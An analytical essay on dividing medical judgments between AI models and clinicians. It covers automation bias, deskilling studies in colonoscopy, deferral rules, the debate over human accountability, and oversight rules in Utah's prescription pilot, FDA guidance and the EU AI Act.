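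Physicians have also failed to benefit from language models that outperformed them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) reports a trial in which access to a model didn't significantly improve the reasoning of 50 physicians, although the model alone scored 16 points higher than physicians with conventional resources. Similarly, the clinicians in Kenya didn't act on many valid alerts.

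*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments in many fields, suggests that this problem is general. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the people alone were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI alone was better.

According to Medical Economics, a *JAMA* essay of August 2026 goes further and concludes that physicians who oversee a superior AI could make care worse. That is possible, but the better of physician or AI alone is a demanding standard, because a service often doesn't know in advance which is better for its patients. An average can also hide the value of a human check that catches a few very dangerous errors but introduces many minor ones.

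### Skill after routine use of AI

Clinicians who rely on AI may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths, including adenomas, which can become cancer. Doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of patients prevent more cancers.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. The AI was on or off depending on the date, so the same 19 experienced doctors still did some procedures without it. The researchers compared these unassisted procedures with those from the three months before the centres introduced the AI.

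Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI, and after its removal. The researchers counted patients in whom the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more. The table gives detection rates without AI.

| Doctors | Before AI | After exposure to AI |
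|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 36.3% |

The fall in detection rate in the Polish study is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after adjusting for age and sex. Because the study compared two periods, some other change in the same months could still explain the fall. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas per procedure in both periods, so they may have been missing mainly less dangerous growths.

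In Norway, detection rates did not change significantly between the first phase and the last for either inexperienced or experienced doctors. AI raised the inexperienced doctors' rate to 39.5% while they used it, but hardly any of the gain remained after its removal when the analysis accounted for which doctor did each procedure. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a true rate of roughly 23% to 31% after the removal, so a moderate loss of skill is possible.

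Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors still used AI on some days and worked without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss may therefore be temporary. They cite a study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when an AI marked growths for them, a habit that could fade once the marks are gone. But a service that divides cases between AI and clinicians never withdraws the AI, so it more closely resembles the Polish arrangement, and the effect, if real, would be permanent there.

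Training with AI may affect doctors differently from relying on it after training. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), doctors who had trained with AI later performed better than those who had trained conventionally. But the study had only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result.

Colonoscopy mostly tests visual search. For a nurse who takes over from a chatbot, the skill most at risk is probably asking the right questions, because the chatbot usually asks them. None of these studies measured that skill.

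### Facts that don't reach the clinician

Agarwal and colleagues' experiment also measured the effect of missing information. The same radiologists read X-rays with and without the clinical history, and their estimates were 4% closer to the specialists' opinion when they had it. The specialists had also seen the history, which probably favours the readings that included it. On the other hand, a radiologist without the history still has the whole image, while a nurse who receives a poor summary of a conversation may have almost nothing else to go on.

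Even rare omissions from a summary can make it not worthwhile to consult a clinician. Suppose the nurse refers 90% of patients with cauda equina syndrome when she has all the facts, but the summary leaves out the decisive symptom for one in 20 patients with the syndrome, and she misses all of those patients. Her sensitivity falls to 85.5%, below the 87% needed to make consulting her worthwhile. More training in recognising the syndrome would not help, because the drop is caused by the missing information and not by a lack of skill.

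A full transcript avoids this only if the nurse has time to read it. In the Boston study of AMIE, some doctors had no chance to read the transcript or the summary before the appointment began. The nurse can also ask the patient the most important questions again. That takes a minute or two and recovers facts missing from any summary because the model never asked about them.

### When only the hard cases are left

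Deferral changes which cases a clinician sees, and this alone can make her look less accurate. In the next example, she correctly judges 96% of easy cases and 72% of hard ones, both before and after the service introduces a model.

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, she judges all 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 912 | 91% |
| After, she judges 200 deferred cases | 50 | 150 | 156 | 78% |

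A manager who saw only the last column might conclude that she had lost skill, or that the model, which now handles mostly easy cases, was the better judge. A developer who expected her old 91% accuracy on deferred cases would make the opposite mistake and defer too many. Comparing her fairly with the model, or with her own past performance, requires cases of the same difficulty.

Selection may eventually change her skill as well. In this example she used to see four easy cases for every hard one, and now sees three hard cases for every easy one. Easy cases teach a clinician how much healthy people vary, so a trainee who never sees them may find it harder to recognise what is abnormal. An experienced clinician might improve, though, because she now gets far more practice with hard cases in the same working hours.

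If a service already sends clinicians a random sample of the model's cases to keep its deferral rule up to date, those cases also give clinicians back some of this practice, and the service can use them to check whether clinicians' accuracy on easy cases has fallen.

### Helping the clinician who receives the case

The best-supported remedy is to show the clinician the case without the model's conclusion. A confidence threshold defers cases to the clinician when the model is uncertain, and in a study by Agarwal and colleagues, seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists less accurate on cases like these. The researchers also calculated the best arrangement for each patient, taking account of the radiologists' time. For most patients, it was either the AI alone or a radiologist who hadn't seen its prediction. This supports the way of dividing cases that Rajpurkar, a co-author, has proposed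 for radiology. However, the calculation used past X-rays, and the radiologists were not working in a system that deferred cases to them.

Hiding the model's conclusion is harder in a conversation, because its guesses appear throughout the transcript. A service could show the nurse the patient's messages and the questions they answered, but leave out the model's diagnoses and advice. The service can show her the advice once she has recorded her own first view. She needs to know it because a patient who was told to rest may have ignored new symptoms for hours.

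Having clinicians record their own view before they see the AI's is a common proposal for countering automation bias, and PRAIM's safety net worked this way. There is little evidence that this is enough. In one part of Agarwal's experiment, 35 radiologists read 50 cases without AI and then reread them with it. The results that showed harm to confident radiologists included this group. But they reread the cases as a separate block, so the test doesn't show what happens when someone sees the AI's answer moments after giving their own.

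In *2-Factor Retrieval*, the AI finds labelled images that resemble the case, and the physician decides whether they match. When the AI was wrong, physicians were about as accurate as they were without AI, which suggests that they relied on their own judgment. Explaining the AI's answer is less promising. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

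Training clinicians to use AI has had mixed results. All 44 physicians in the GPT-4o trial had completed a 20-hour course in using AI, yet those who received flawed advice still did worse. Agarwal's radiologists had read about the AI's accuracy and studied 50 examples of its output, but they still combined the AI's output badly with their own opinion. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports signs of overreliance in its own simulation, but cites other work suggesting that language models help physicians more when the physicians receive training.

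*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* compared physicians with and without access to a language model. All 60 had received AI training, so the trial can measure what the model adds for trained physicians but not what the training adds. Better training could still help a lot. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if radiologists correctly combined the AI's predictions with their own judgment, a radiologist with AI help would be the best option for many more patients. Practice cases that show clinicians afterward whether the AI was right would address mistakes in combining the two more directly than a general course.

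There is a good rationale for structured summaries, but the evidence for them is weaker. A fixed form listing warning signs, like the one for checking a reset, would make the omission in the earlier example visible. The PreA trial provides some evidence that a chatbot can help prepare for a consultation without taking over the physician's reasoning, but the trial compared notes, so it couldn't detect what the chatbot had failed to pass on.

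A service can test any of these remedies by giving its clinicians past cases with known outcomes, in the same format and with the same time limit as real deferrals. Their accuracy on this test is the figure to use in the deferral rule. The test has to be large to be useful, because even with 400 past patients who had the syndrome, a measured sensitivity of 90% would be uncertain by about three points in either direction, which is as large as the nurse's margin at turn 5.

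## Which judgments should stay with people whatever the accuracy

Every rule so far assigns a judgment to the person or AI likely to do less harm. Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard argue instead that some judgments belong to people even if a model would make them more accurately, because someone has to weigh the patient's circumstances, accept the risk and answer for the result. Their commentary appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* and is summarised in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026).

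### The argument from accountability

Parsons and Rodman accept that AI can already match or exceed doctors at some tasks, such as diagnosis from written cases. Their argument is about what to do after the diagnosis, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, so it has no single correct answer.
2. Many real patients differ from those in trials and guidelines, so good care sometimes departs from the technically correct choice.
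3. Someone must answer for that departure.
4. Only someone with a stake in the outcome can answer for it, and an AI has none.
5. A clinician must therefore own the decision, and must reason about it instead of merely approving it.

The American College of Physicians similarly asks that AI support and not replace physicians' independent judgment about each patient's needs and values (RheumNow, *ACP Position Statements on the Ethics of AI in Medical Practice*, 2026).

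The first two steps are convincing, but they support the patient's authority at least as much as the clinician's. If the right treatment depends on which risks a woman is willing to take, she should choose.

The fourth step is weaker, because a hospital or company can also answer for a decision, by paying compensation or losing its licence. Parsons and Rodman reply that a clinician who will answer for the result weighs options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". That may be true, but any resulting improvement in care should appear in patients' outcomes, and an ordinary deferral rule would already count it in the clinician's favour. A stake in the outcome can also distort a decision, as when a doctor orders a needless scan for fear of blame.

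A narrower claim remains, that a patient harmed by a decision deserves an explanation from someone who made it for reasons and can defend them. Showing that an AI is accurate does not refute this claim.

### The cost of a less accurate human

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue the opposite in the *JAMA* essay of August 2026. They expect AI alone to outperform physicians, including those who use AI, at five tasks: questioning patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. The essay's opening paragraphs appear in Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*

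Suppose that among 1,000 patients with a dangerous condition, a model misses 20 and a clinician misses 50. If the clinician's judgment always replaces the model's, 30 more patients go undiagnosed. If one in five of them dies, six people die so that a human can answer for the decision. Anyone who defends human control regardless of accuracy has to explain why it justifies those deaths.

The evidence that AI is already better comes mostly from simulations and written cases. According to Medical Economics, the essay cites a test in which OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 physicians on a subset of them. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) cautions that such comparisons do not show that AI is safe or effective in real care. The essay also cites one randomised trial with real patients. People with type 2 diabetes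 who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

Emanuel and his co-authors also need to show that physicians make results worse when they check an AI that is better than they are. Besides the meta-analysis of 106 experiments discussed earlier, they cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that physicians working with AI did not outperform AI alone. That supports only the weaker claim that the physician adds nothing on average. They also compare medicine to chess, where computers alone had overtaken the best human–computer teams by 2017. But unlike chess players, who agree on what counts as winning, patients with the same disease can want different things.

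Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Two of the essay's authors, Neal and Vinod Khosla, have stakes in AI health companies, and physicians' organisations have an obvious reason to defend physicians' authority.

### Two patients with the same slipped disc

We can test the two arguments on a case where the model diagnoses better but the treatment depends on what the patient values. Suppose a scan rules out cauda equina syndrome in the woman with back pain but shows a slipped disc, which may be causing her leg pain. When the model identifies the disc as the cause, it is right 95% of the time, and a surgeon is right 88% of the time. Without an operation, the pain will last another six months. An operation shortens that to one month if the disc is the cause and doesn't help otherwise, and it carries a 2% risk of a serious complication.

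The decision now depends only on how bad a complication would be for the patient. One patient, who can't work while she is in pain, considers a complication as bad as 100 months of pain. Another, who can rest at home and dreads surgery, considers it as bad as 400 months. The table gives the expected harm in months of pain.

| | Operation, model's diagnosis | Operation, surgeon's diagnosis | No operation |
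|---|---|---|---|
| Complication as bad as 100 months | 3.25 | 3.60 | 6 |
| Complication as bad as 400 months | 9.25 | 9.60 | 6 |

The first patient should have the operation and the second should not, whoever makes the diagnosis. Using the surgeon's diagnosis instead of the model's loses 0.35 months, while operating on the second patient against her own priorities loses 3.25 months. In this example, getting the patient's values right matters far more than having the better diagnostician.

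Emanuel and his co-authors are right about the diagnosis, since overruling the model would usually do harm. Parsons and Rodman are right that greater diagnostic accuracy can't settle which treatment to choose. But neither argument shows that the surgeon should make that choice. His part is to help the patient work out what she wants, since few people know how many months of pain they would accept to avoid a complication. A model might do this well too, and researchers could test whether it does, but the choice would still be the patient's.

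A service faces the same kind of choice when it sets up a deferral rule. Consulting the nurse was the best option at turn 5, assuming a missed case does as much harm as 100 needless referrals. If the figure were 1,000, the model should refer the woman at once, because the nurse misses one case in ten. People can't get this figure by measuring accuracy, so they have to set it and take responsibility for it, even in a service where the model then makes every individual judgment.

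### Leaving the diagnosis to the model and the treatment to people

A middle position gives the diagnosis to the model and the treatment decision to the clinician and patient. The two camps are closer to this position than they seem, because Emanuel and his co-authors claim that AI is good at treatment that follows guidelines, while Parsons and Rodman are most concerned with patients who don't fit the guidelines.

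The main objection is that a clinician who can't judge the diagnosis only appears to decide. If the surgeon can't tell when the model has wrongly identified the disc as the cause, he accepts a risk he can't assess. Parsons and Rodman themselves say that a clinician owns a decision only if he still reasons about it.

But doctors already act on laboratory results they couldn't produce themselves. They can do so responsibly because they know how often the test is wrong and notice when a result doesn't fit the patient. The surgeon could likewise discuss the operation sensibly if he knew the diagnosis was 95% likely to be right. The objection is stronger when the model's reliability changes with context, because the surgeon may then be relying on a 95% figure that no longer applies.

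The objection also matters more when the diagnosis practically determines the treatment. A clinician who simply accepts a model's diagnosis of cauda equina syndrome has hardly made a decision, because little remains to weigh after that diagnosis. In minor illness, a wrong diagnosis may not change the plan. Doctronic, an American company with a medical chatbot, compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care visits. According to its proposal in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the leading diagnosis matched in 81% of visits and the treatment plan in 99.2%. So in at least 18% of visits, the AI and the clinician disagreed about the diagnosis but had compatible plans.

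### Prescription renewals in Utah

The medical reference service epocrates points out that US regulation and liability still assume a supervising human. State and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived those requirements for Doctronic and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

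Under the agreement, which the parties signed in October 2025 for 12 months with one possible extension, the AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew controlled drugs. It asks patients about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in their health. A case can reach a physician in three ways:

- The patient can ask for a physician at any point.
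- The pharmacist can refer a renewal to one of Doctronic's physicians.
- The system refers a case automatically if it is too complex, if information conflicts, or if the patient may have a complication from the medicine.

In the pilot, physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it is sent. They then review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. Even if they found no serious errors in the first 1,250 patients, the true serious-error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 400.

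After about three months, the Doctronic pilot was still in its first phase and nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that the state's AI experiment has since grown to include pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI.

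The agreement also changes who answers for a mistake. Utah's licensing division won't discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, as long as the clinician doesn't deal directly with the patient. Such a clinician has neither reasoned about the decision nor risked a licence over it, and so doesn't own it in Parsons and Rodman's sense. Patients can still sue Doctronic, but the company's terms of service said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026 the state's AI office proposed in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) to remove the malpractice waiver and lift the cap for renewals.

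Holding the company accountable may be enough for a routine blood-pressure tablet, which requires little judgment. The office also considers the harm of making patients wait for a human, citing an estimate that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed. But it concedes that a patient's full medical record matters most in long-term illness, and the AI can work without that record. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

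### US rules on clinical decision software

Federal law doesn't reserve diagnosis or treatment decisions for people. Instead, it exempts some software from regulation as a medical device if a professional remains in charge. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance dated 29 January, explains the four conditions. The software must:

1. not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace;
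2. work from medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines;
3. support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing the professional's judgment;
4. let the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on it.

A chatbot that advises patients directly fails the third condition, so it counts as a device, though the FDA chooses not to enforce device requirements for some low-risk software. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because the professional probably won't have time to review the reasoning.

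One example in the guidance is close to the case of the woman with back pain. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a professional a single recommended care pathway for chronic low back pain, but it does intend to oversee software that does the same for acute back pain due to trauma or another emergency.

The fourth condition addresses the worry about clinicians who only appear to decide, but it concerns what the software is intended to let them do. A clinician who could review the reasoning may still accept the recommendation without reviewing it.

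### Human oversight in the EU

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it. The article doesn't require a human to make each medical decision.

It also doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency patient triage. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

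Medical devices may be exempted from the duty before it takes effect. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed exempting them from the Act's high-risk requirements while keeping the power to set specific rules later, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. The 2026 regulation left them covered, but MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, now hopes to change this through the revision of EU device law.

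### Reliability that changes during a conversation

None of these rules directly addresses a model that becomes less reliable during a conversation. Utah's automatic referrals depend on what the patient reports, not on the length of the chat. Doctronic also promises to have a language model review every interaction, which might catch a decline, but the agreement doesn't require anyone to measure accuracy by turn. None of the FDA's four conditions concerns the length of a conversation. The EU Act requires consistent accuracy over a system's lifecycle and overseers who can detect unexpected performance. A regulator could interpret these requirements to cover long conversations, but the Act sets no test for them.

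Utah's AI office has proposed rules that would require a physician's involvement at set times. For certain drugs that prevent blood clots, the first renewal would last 30 days, the patient would see a physician at about day 90, and a physician would then review the case twice a year. Signs of bleeding would trigger a referral at any time.

Regulators could extend this approach to conversations without much new paperwork. Doctronic already has to report each month how often its AI and the reviewing physicians agree. Breaking that figure down by conversation length would show whether agreement falls in longer chats, but reviewers would also have to judge cases without seeing the AI's decision.
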